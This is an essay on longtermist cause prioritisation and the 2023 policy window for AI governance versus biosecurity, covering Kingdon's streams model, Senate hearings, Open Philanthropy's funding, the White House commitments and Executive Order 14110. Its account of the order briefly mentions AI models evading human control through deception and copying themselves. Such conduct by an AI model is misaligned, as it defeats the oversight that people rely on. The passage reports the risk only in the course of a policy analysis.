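# The 2023 opening for AI policy and the choice between AI governance and biosecurity

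## Policy windows and how longtermists choose causes

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, partly by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Longtermists give money and choose careers with that aim, and two of the causes they have backed most heavily are AI governance and biosecurity. AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, above all deliberate or engineered ones. In 2023 governments began to act on risks from advanced AI, while the main US preparedness law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), lapsed. Longtermists had to decide whether this meant that their next dollar or working year would achieve more in AI governance, or only that more people were talking about AI.

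The argument for longtermism rests on how many people may live in the future. If humanity survives for even a small part of the time the Earth stays habitable, most of the people who will ever live are not yet born. Anyone who gives those lives equal weight will care a great deal about events that would prevent all of them. On this reasoning, a disaster that societies recover from, however terrible, matters less than one that leaves no survivors.

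Advanced AI and engineered pandemics rank high among longtermist causes because many longtermists think either could plausibly kill everyone. Humans have survived natural plagues for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some evidence that the next one will not cause extinction. There is no such record for pathogens designed to spread easily and kill most of the people they infect. With AI, the worry is that developers will build systems more capable than people and fail to control what those systems pursue. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. These are one person's judgments, and other forecasters have given far lower estimates, but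 longtermists typically rank the risks in this order.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Longtermists usually compare causes on three factors rather than on severity alone, because the worst danger may be one that money can do little about, or one that already has plenty of funding. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already receives relative to its size. Tractability is how much progress an extra unit of money or work would produce.

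80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these into quantities that multiply together. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, and 80,000 Hours credits the underlying work to the foundation Open Philanthropy and to the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford.) The product is the good that an extra dollar does:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

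The first term is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. They are defined this way so that the intermediate units cancel. 80,000 Hours makes tractability measurable by asking what share of the problem doubling current resources would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling might reduce the damage by 10 to 100 percent where progress is easy and by 1 percent where it is slow.

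Suppose that completely solving either of two problems, A or B, would do 10,000 units of good. Funders spend $100 million a year on A, and doubling that would solve 10 percent of it. An extra $1 million is a hundredth of a doubling, so it solves about a thousandth of the problem and does about 10 units of good. Funders spend $50 million a year on B, and doubling that would solve 2 percent of it, so an extra $1 million does about 4 units of good there, less than it would on A. If legislators then take an interest in B and progress on it becomes five times as easy, the extra $1 million does about 20 units of good on B, twice as much as on A.

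| Problem | Current spending | Share solved by a doubling | Good done by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 10% | 10 units |
| B, before legislators take an interest | $50 million | 2% | 4 units |
| B, after legislators take an interest | $50 million | 10% | 20 units |
| B, after other funders follow them | $200 million | 10% | 5 units |

A donor who moves to B early, while spending is still $50 million, does twice as much good as a donor who stays with A. A donor who moves last does half as much, even though B is just as important as before.

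Real estimates are much rougher than this. An early version of the method scored each factor on a logarithmic scale, so that adding the scores was equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records the 2016 result, in which AI risk ranked first, at over a thousand times the promise of health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area. A gap that size depends heavily on the starting assumptions, and Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* notes that 80,000 Hours urged caution in reading the scores. Even with better numbers, the framework would still compare only whole problems. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* reproduces a description of it as "simply a heuristic", since a low-ranked cause may contain an outstanding opportunity and people can waste money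 in a high-ranked one. Somebody who has chosen AI governance still has to find an effective project within it.

The formula assumes that a little more money buys a little more progress, which is roughly true of distributing vaccines but less true of passing legislation. Advocates can work on a bill for ten years without progress and then see it pass in a month, so the tractability of a policy goal depends on when they pursue it.

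### Kingdon's account of agenda setting

The best-known account of why such months come when they do is in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon wanted to explain how a subject gets onto the agenda, meaning the list of things that officials and the people around them take seriously at a given time. He rejected the textbook sequence in which a politician identifies a problem, civil servants work out the options and the politician picks the best. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that he treated these as separate streams of activity that can run in any order.

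The problem stream is about which conditions officials come to regard as problems. Officials watch indicators such as deaths and costs, and they hear complaints about existing programmes. They give serious attention to only a fraction of the troubles they could consider, and which ones they choose depends on how people describe a trouble as well as how bad it is. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which over five decades has been described as a popular product that brings in jobs and tax revenue, a harmful but legal habit, and part of a public health epidemic. Each description supports a different policy, or none.

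The policy stream consists of proposals. Over years, researchers, congressional staff, planners and interest-group analysts circulate, criticise and recombine ideas in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". To survive, a proposal has to look technically feasible, fit the specialists' values, have a tolerable cost and stand some chance of acceptance by the public and elected politicians. Kingdon called the slow adjustment that gets a proposal to this point "softening", and it often leaves a reduced version of the original idea. Many proposals began as answers to a different problem.

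The politics stream supplies the motive to act. It includes the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and changes in who holds office. Politicians sometimes change their minds because they sense that the public has, but often nothing changes until an election replaces them.

A policy window opens when the three streams meet. It is a limited period in which an issue has enough political attention for new measures to pass. Somebody usually has to bring the streams together. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs are people or groups that prepare a proposal and promote it when a window opens. He wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". The solution often comes before the problem that justifies it. Politicians' attention moves on too quickly for anyone to design a good law from scratch after a crisis has begun. Donors therefore have to do much of the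 spending that is useful during a window before it opens, when nobody knows whether one will come.

According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most policy windows close unused. Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows* reproduces a summary of Kingdon's reasons. People may believe they have dealt with the problem, even if they have not, or conclude that their effort is not making progress. The crisis may pass, or a key official may leave. Advocates may also fail to unite behind a single alternative, the only reason on the list they can do much about. Some windows open on a known date, after an election or when a law comes up for renewal. PAHPA's expiry in 2023 gave pandemic policy a window of this kind, while AI policy had no comparable date.

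Unscheduled windows often follow a focusing event, a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that such events are typically rare and harmful, and that their effects vary by policy field. Kingdon argued that when the agenda is crowded, even a major event may fail to hold attention unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds". *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa, cites him for the similar point that an event's effect passes unless firmer evidence of a problem comes with it.

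The 2003 SARS outbreak shows what a focusing event can achieve and how long its effects can last. In *Global health in the European Union*, Aluttis, Krafft and Brand (2014) say the outbreak led to the creation of the European Centre for Disease Control, a revision of the International Health Regulations and a new prominence for health in EU foreign policy. In 2010 the European Commission set out a broad global health policy, held a large conference in Brussels and planned a programme of action to follow. By July 2013 it had postponed the programme indefinitely. Aluttis and colleagues attribute this partly to the financial crisis, which shifted attention to economic recovery, and partly to disagreement among advocates about what "global health" meant, which kept them from pressing for a single goal. The disease agency was a specific response to SARS and remained after the alarm had passed,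 but the broader agenda did not get past a policy statement.

Kingdon's scheme is one of the most widely used in the study of public policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 peer-reviewed articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. They also report the standing complaint that researchers use the same words for different things and seldom measure them. A policy window is easier to recognise after a law has passed than beforehand, and Cairney and Zahariadis concede that major policy change is hard to predict. The scheme is more useful as a list of what has to be in place (a recognised problem, a finished proposal, a willing government) than as a forecast.

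### Salience and tractability

Salience is how much attention an issue gets from the public, the press and officials. Tractability is how much difference one more dollar or one more person would make. In politics the two often rise together, because attention gives politicians a reason to act and creates an opening for proposals that are already prepared. Donors see the same news coverage, so the issue feels urgent to them too. But salience can also rise without tractability, in several ways.

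Attention to an issue attracts both competitors and opponents. Cairney and Zahariadis observe that when a major bill looks likely to pass, many participants arrive, each hoping to attach a favourite measure to it. That helps an advocate whose proposal can be added to someone else's bill, but it also means more competition for everyone. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, argue that the launch of ChatGPT was a focusing event that strengthened the large technology companies, whose wealth and technical position let them reshape policy in their own interest. If they are right, the event that brought AI to legislators' attention also made it harder to pass anything the companies disliked. A technical rule that only a few specialists care about can be much easier to pass.

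Policymakers may also focus on a different version of the problem. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 US federal government documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, when AI was already a prominent subject in Washington. The documents mentioned ethics strikingly often, but most of the events and statistics in them concerned economic gain and rivalry with other countries, and the ethical statements frequently led to no specific proposal. Schiff suggests that the available proposals seemed to fail on technical feasibility or fit with prevailing values, two of Kingdon's tests for survival in the policy stream. He was studying concerns such as privacy and fairness rather than human extinction, but the same difficulty applies there, because legislators can discuss AI at length while thinking mainly of jobs or China.

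As an issue becomes prominent, other people's money and work flow into it, so some of what a new donor would have paid for happens anyway (the last row of the table). 80,000 Hours has long warned readers, in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, that people tend to take up whatever problem first catches their attention, and that the problems everyone is already discussing are probably not the ones where an extra person does the most good. A policy window is the main exception, since the discussion itself may make progress possible for a short time. Whether it does depends on the state of the other two streams and on how many capable people are already working on the issue.

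At the end of 2022, biosecurity looked better placed than AI governance. COVID-19 was receding and the public was tired of it, but every legislator had just lived through a pandemic, and PAHPA was due for renewal by the end of September 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, too recently for governments to have reacted. In an article accepted that December, Schiff wrote of AI that "the policy window is not yet closed", but gave no sign that he expected it to open much wider within months. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) was the main funder of both causes. Its position was stronger because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had financed a large rival fund, had just gone bankrupt. Open Philanthropy's view of where an additional dollar would do the most good therefore mattered a great deal to both fields.

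## How AI risk reached government agendas in 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event because it was not a disaster. People saw the free chatbot write essays and working code and told others about it, and about 100 million people used it within two months. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion of ChatGPT, argues that researchers should count product launches and public prototypes as focusing events, since people's reactions to them reveal where their interests conflict. Politicians could try the chatbot themselves and see what had changed without a briefing. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing".

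### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The first prominent demand for action was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. For the longer run, they proposed government measures including dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, independent audits and liability for harm.

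Within a week, over 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, 2023). The total later passed 31,000. Two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed early, as did three researchers at Google's DeepMind, but The Decoder found nobody from OpenAI among the first 1,125 names. In a footnote, the signatories listed gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more transmissible or harmful, among the technologies that society had already paused.

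No major laboratory paused, and Congress never seriously considered requiring a pause. The letter's other proposals received more attention. A dedicated agency, independent audits and liability all came up on 16 May at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's first hearing on AI oversight, and the Future of Life Institute sent a memorandum for the record.

That record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), opens with the chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, playing a recording of his own cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licences and safety tests for models above some threshold of capability. Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the full committee, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant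 requires a licence, and proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licences. Altman agreed, as did Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Only Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted, preferring to build on existing regulators and set rules for particular uses of AI. The law firm Pillsbury counted three other senators who supported the idea of a federal agency.

The agreement was remarkable for a first hearing, but much of it was not about extinction. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, whose loss was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. Other senators asked about songwriters' royalties, local newspapers, false information about polling places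 and the right to sue. The advocates' main concern received very little of the attention given to AI at the hearing, as in the federal documents that Schiff studied.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, tried to focus attention on that risk with a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a "global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers on the same scale. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award with him for their work on neural networks. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. Other signatories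 included professors at Chinese universities, researchers who study pandemics, and a former president of Estonia.

The organisers deliberately kept the *Statement on AI Risk* short. They explained in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted experts who shared the concern to know how many others did. In the announcement *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, a supporter hoped the statement would move the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions people regard as respectable. In Kingdon's terms, the statement belonged entirely to the problem stream. It contained no policy, which helps explain how company heads could sign it two months after a letter proposing to halt their work.

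The organisers compared AI risk to pandemics because readers had just lived through one and already knew it was serious. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said, "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19," and argued that governments should set up institutions for AI before a similar shock. The comparison depended on governments having made pandemics a lasting priority, but four months later Congress let PAHPA lapse.

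Some governments had already changed their tone, and Verdict (2023) traces the change in Britain. On 29 March, Rishi Sunak's government published a "pro-innovation" policy paper that left AI to existing regulators. On 24 May, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street to discuss disinformation, national security and existential threats. By June he was preparing to tell President Biden that Britain wanted to lead on AI regulation. The leaders of the G7 group of large democracies had also called for "guardrails" on advanced AI at their Hiroshima summit in May, emphasising human rights and privacy.

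The White House press secretary laughed when a reporter raised the possibility of extinction from AI. A few months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the administration's research plan called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The centre took this as a sign of how fast attitudes were changing, which seems fair. Its own statement cannot have prompted the research plan or Sunak's meeting, because both came a week earlier.

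### Measuring the attention

Polls, searches and counts of regulation all suggest that attention to AI jumped after ChatGPT, but none of these measures is very good. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and presented it as part of a growing public sentiment. Its press release does not name the pollster or give an earlier figure, so readers cannot tell from it whether concern had grown. The poll is also a poor measure of how much the issue mattered to people, because someone can agree with a pollster that AI is dangerous without ever mentioning it to a member of Congress or changing a vote.

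An independent analyst combined a decade of worldwide coverage from GDELT, a database of news articles, with Google's figures on searches for AI and a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. Regulatory events rose from 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 per month afterwards. The analyst found no regulation that resulted from earlier milestones, such as the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over a champion Go player. This fits the idea that a product millions of people could use mattered more to politicians than a technical advance they could only read about.

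The rise in regulation coincided with the largest jump in searches anywhere in the data and with the most favourable sustained press coverage, which counts against the common belief that frightening stories drive regulation. Once the analyst accounted for search interest, the amount of news coverage did not help predict regulatory events. Search interest predicted more favourable coverage (p = 0.006, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link), but coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905). If these results are right, the public noticed ChatGPT on its own and journalists followed.

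These results need a good deal of caution. The analyst's tests could not show whether public attention leads to regulation or whether new products, searches, news and laws were all rising together. The list of events is also short, with about 14 from the eight years before ChatGPT and about 37 from the three years after if the two rates cover the whole period, and one person chose them. It includes regulatory events of any kind, so a higher rate means more activity but not necessarily stronger rules. Some of that activity would have happened anyway, since the European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The count is reasonable evidence that a policy window opened, but a donor would also need to know who could use it.

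### What policy entrepreneurs had ready

Several organisations with longtermist funding already had people and proposals in Washington. Much of the public information about them comes from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which examined the grants of Open Philanthropy. The money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported these grants, among others:

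| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million | before its launch in 2019 |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| First group of Horizon fellows | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| RAND, a large policy research organisation, for work on AI risk | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
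| RAND, for work on biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

About $105 million of this roughly $120 million was committed by the end of 2022, before ChatGPT had affected Congress. Most of it went to CSET, which studies emerging technology in general, so only part of it paid for work on extinction risk. Still, the dates fit Kingdon's claim that the useful preparation happens while the policy window is closed.

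The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology specialists who work temporarily in government or at think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits do this for congressional and federal offices, which are short of technical staff. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022, and by the autumn of 2023 it was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to develop AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. Young's fellow worked mainly on biosecurity, so the programme gave longtermists a presence in both fields. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees with a large role in writing AI rules.

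On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, according to RAND, it was not yet final. Four weeks later, Graham and Altman publicly discussed licences. Politico's account does not show that either man had seen Alstott's draft, and Graham drew his argument from nuclear power plants, but staff who wanted to write a licensing bill could have started from Alstott's plan. By the autumn, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a legislative framework that included licensing.

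Preparation also made smaller contributions possible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, had a project on AI safety. The day after the May hearing, CNAS (2023) published its researchers' reactions for journalists to quote. Alstott and CSET's director testified to a Senate panel in September, and the Republican senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

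In a review of 2023, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the degree of public interest had surprised the organisation but the advances in AI had not. Open Philanthropy had supported people in the field since 2015, and he judged them "well-prepared to play important roles in the policy debate". He thought that without this work policymakers "would have been slower to act". Berger was assessing his own organisation's grants, and his claim would be hard to check. The British and American governments might have moved just as fast on the advice of AI companies and of academics who had never received a grant.

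### The dispute over the funders' influence

Critics interviewed by Politico thought the preparation had worked too well. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract legislators from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and weaker privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and co-author of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the extinction scenarios "speculative science fiction" and expected Congress to give the subject "one shot" and then stop paying attention. RAND replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Analysts can, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, and a short window forces people with different priorities to compete for the same few months. In June, the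 Center for AI Safety tried to reduce the conflict by supporting some of the AI ethics community's proposals, including legal liability for developers, which would cover both copyright infringement and chemical weapons.

Raji made a more specific complaint about licensing, arguing that only a few companies could comply with such a regime, so it would entrench them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies likely to benefit, had close ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not draft laws that might benefit their backers.

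Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and was not an investment, and that the programme officer had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his own stake into philanthropy. Levine also disputed the argument about competition, writing that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and leave start-ups free because their systems are less dangerous. Whether he was right depends on where the threshold lies and how fast start-ups grow. A small company below the threshold avoids the cost of a licence only until it tries to catch up with the leaders. Not all the companies saw licensing as an advantage either. In June 2023 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", which was close to the critics' objection.

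Horizon's independence was easier to check. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk nor directed them to particular offices. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also promised "ideological diversity". Zwetsloot did not answer when the reporter asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who backed the fellows, which would have addressed much of the complaint regardless of who was right about AI.

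Open Philanthropy addressed the criticism again in its review of the year. Berger wrote that people were right to ask hard questions about Open Philanthropy's incentives, that he wanted other funders to enter the field, and that its grantees disagreed "profoundly" about the risks. One of his examples was biosecurity, where some researchers had reported that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while a RAND paper had found that current models did not add to the risk.

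Politico documented money, jobs and meetings, but it did not identify a provision that a fellow had put into a bill, and Congress passed no licensing law that year. The senators' offices said that they made their own decisions, which they would have said whether or not it was true. Open Philanthropy and its critics agreed that the preparation had made a difference, but both had reasons to believe so, since it justified Open Philanthropy's grants and the critics' alarm.

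### How technology companies used the same window

The companies that build AI had more money than any foundation and a product that people wanted to discuss. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that the Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. People from the technology industry were the largest group of witnesses. Leach sorted the testimony by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead in it.

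Senator Blumenthal expressed the first belief more firmly than Altman had. Altman said at the May hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed the pause that two of that day's witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had asked for in March, saying "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach treats such remarks as evidence that industry shaped what legislators thought possible.

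Her examples do not always support that order of events. She quotes an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. As Leach herself describes, American politicians have talked about technology and national leadership in this way for decades, so some may have needed no persuading. The hearings show that industry and senators shared assumptions that left little room for a proposal as drastic as a pause, but they are weaker evidence about who persuaded whom.

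Khanal and colleagues see ChatGPT's launch as a gain for the large technology companies, and find that these companies influence every part of the policy process. Their poster uses Kingdon's streams to explain how. The companies affect which problems people notice by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work and controlling the platforms and advertising that journalism depends on. They affect which proposals look practical because governments already run on their infrastructure, which makes solutions using their technology seem cheap and feasible. They influence politics by paying for lobbyists and campaigns and by hiring former officials. DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* highlights another suggestion from the paper, that companies with generative AI can search large amounts of data for emerging issues and be the first to describe them to the public.

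If this is right, it is a difficulty for Kingdon's account as well as for advocates. A company that can influence the problem, the proposal and the politicians does not have to wait for the three streams to meet. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh call such companies "super policy entrepreneurs". They use the term as an ideal type, a deliberately pure description to compare real cases with. In the National University of Singapore's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* (2026), Taeihagh said that he and his co-authors had expected more clashes between the companies and governments but found something closer to "symbiosis". He added that public backlash can still stop the companies.

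Most of the methods on the poster are older than ChatGPT. Google and Microsoft were hiring academics and lobbying long before 2022, so it is hard to say how much power ChatGPT's launch added. The theory also treats the companies as a single group, although IBM and OpenAI publicly disagreed in May 2023 about whether the United States needed an AI agency.

OpenAI's record shows how quickly a company's support for regulation can fade, which the dispute about Open Philanthropy leaves unclear. On 16 May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for licensing, when Congress had no licensing bill to vote on. Nine days later, according to Verdict, he said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, a real bill with obligations for companies like his. He withdrew the threat the next day, after members of the European Parliament criticised him. In May 2025 he returned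 to the Senate with executives from Microsoft and two other companies. As Axios reported in *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025), they asked for minimal regulation and maximum government support, and Altman warned that policy could easily "go too far". Researchers at RAND and executives at OpenAI had both supported licensing in the spring of 2023, but the executives faced pressure from investors and competitors, and advocates would have been wrong to count on them as lasting allies.

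The companies' presence in Washington kept growing after the first excitement had passed. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, a report by a consumer group that favours stricter rules, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI there grew by nearly 170 percent in three years. The companies still cannot get whatever laws they like. When Altman and Amodei proposed sweeping plans, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) warned that these might prove "pipe dreams" because Congress has so often failed to pass technology legislation. Inaction by Congress suits a company that wants to avoid regulation, but the groups that Open Philanthropy funded needed a law or an executive decision before attention moved elsewhere.

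## What governments adopted in 2023

By the end of 2023, advocates of AI regulation had several executive decisions and a provisional EU deal, but no new American law. To judge the value of each measure, a donor needed to know whom it bound, what it required, what would happen to anyone who ignored it, and who could cancel it. The answers also affect durability, the chance that a measure stays in force and is applied. Pledges are much faster to obtain than statutes, but a company can drop a pledge quickly, while repealing a statute can take years.

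### The companies' voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, with help from independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on each major new model, study social harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

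The testing commitment came closest to longtermists' concerns. The companies agreed to give particular attention to whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws, what it can do when connected to other tools or physical equipment, and whether it can copy itself.

The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and every other model already released. The companies therefore promised little about the products they were selling at the time. The commitments also did not require a company to test its next model if that model only matched GPT-4.

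The voluntary commitments had no deadline, inspector or penalty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) identified one legal risk, that the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception, which it can act against. Such a case would probably be stronger against a company that falsely claimed to be testing its models than against one that openly announced it had stopped. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but any of them could leave sooner.

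In September eight more companies joined, including IBM and Nvidia. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Officials had already promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation in July, in a fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The order came three months after that promise, but no such legislation followed.

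### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Executive orders instruct federal agencies and need no vote in Congress. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages and covers workers' rights, discrimination, consumer protection, privacy, recruitment of technical staff and the government's own use of AI. It also includes a provision on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the order a win for people who thought AI's immediate risks mattered more than distant ones. Much of the order directed agencies to write guidance, plans and reports, but Section 4.2 applied to private companies.

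In that section, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities. The third example made loss of human control, the danger that worries many longtermists most, part of an official definition.

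Companies would have to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They would also have to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on such tests. Until then, companies would have to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

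This is very close to the list the companies had accepted in July. The order added a legal duty to report red-team test results to the government, but apparently no duty to run the tests, because the interim wording covers "any red-team testing that the company has conducted".

The definition of a dual-use model is hard to apply before anyone has built the model, so Biden also set a threshold in computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Outside experts estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

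Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. The threshold there was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second within one data centre. The two numbers fit together:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

In practice, training runs at well below a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so a cluster at the threshold for clusters would need several weeks to train a model at the threshold for models. Any cluster that could train one much faster would already be on the government's list.

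Biden's authority for these demands came from the Defense Production Act, a law from the start of the Korean War that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order presents the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Using the Act allowed Biden to act without Congress, but it also left the demands open to legal challenge, because a company could have argued that a law about wartime supply did not cover them.

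The duty was much weaker than the licences that Altman and Graham had discussed in May. A company would have to tell the government about a dangerous model, but section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop its training or release. No company yet had to report when the year ended. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the requirement. Biden also told the department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, but these were further off, since a proposed regulation normally has to go through public comment before it binds anyone.

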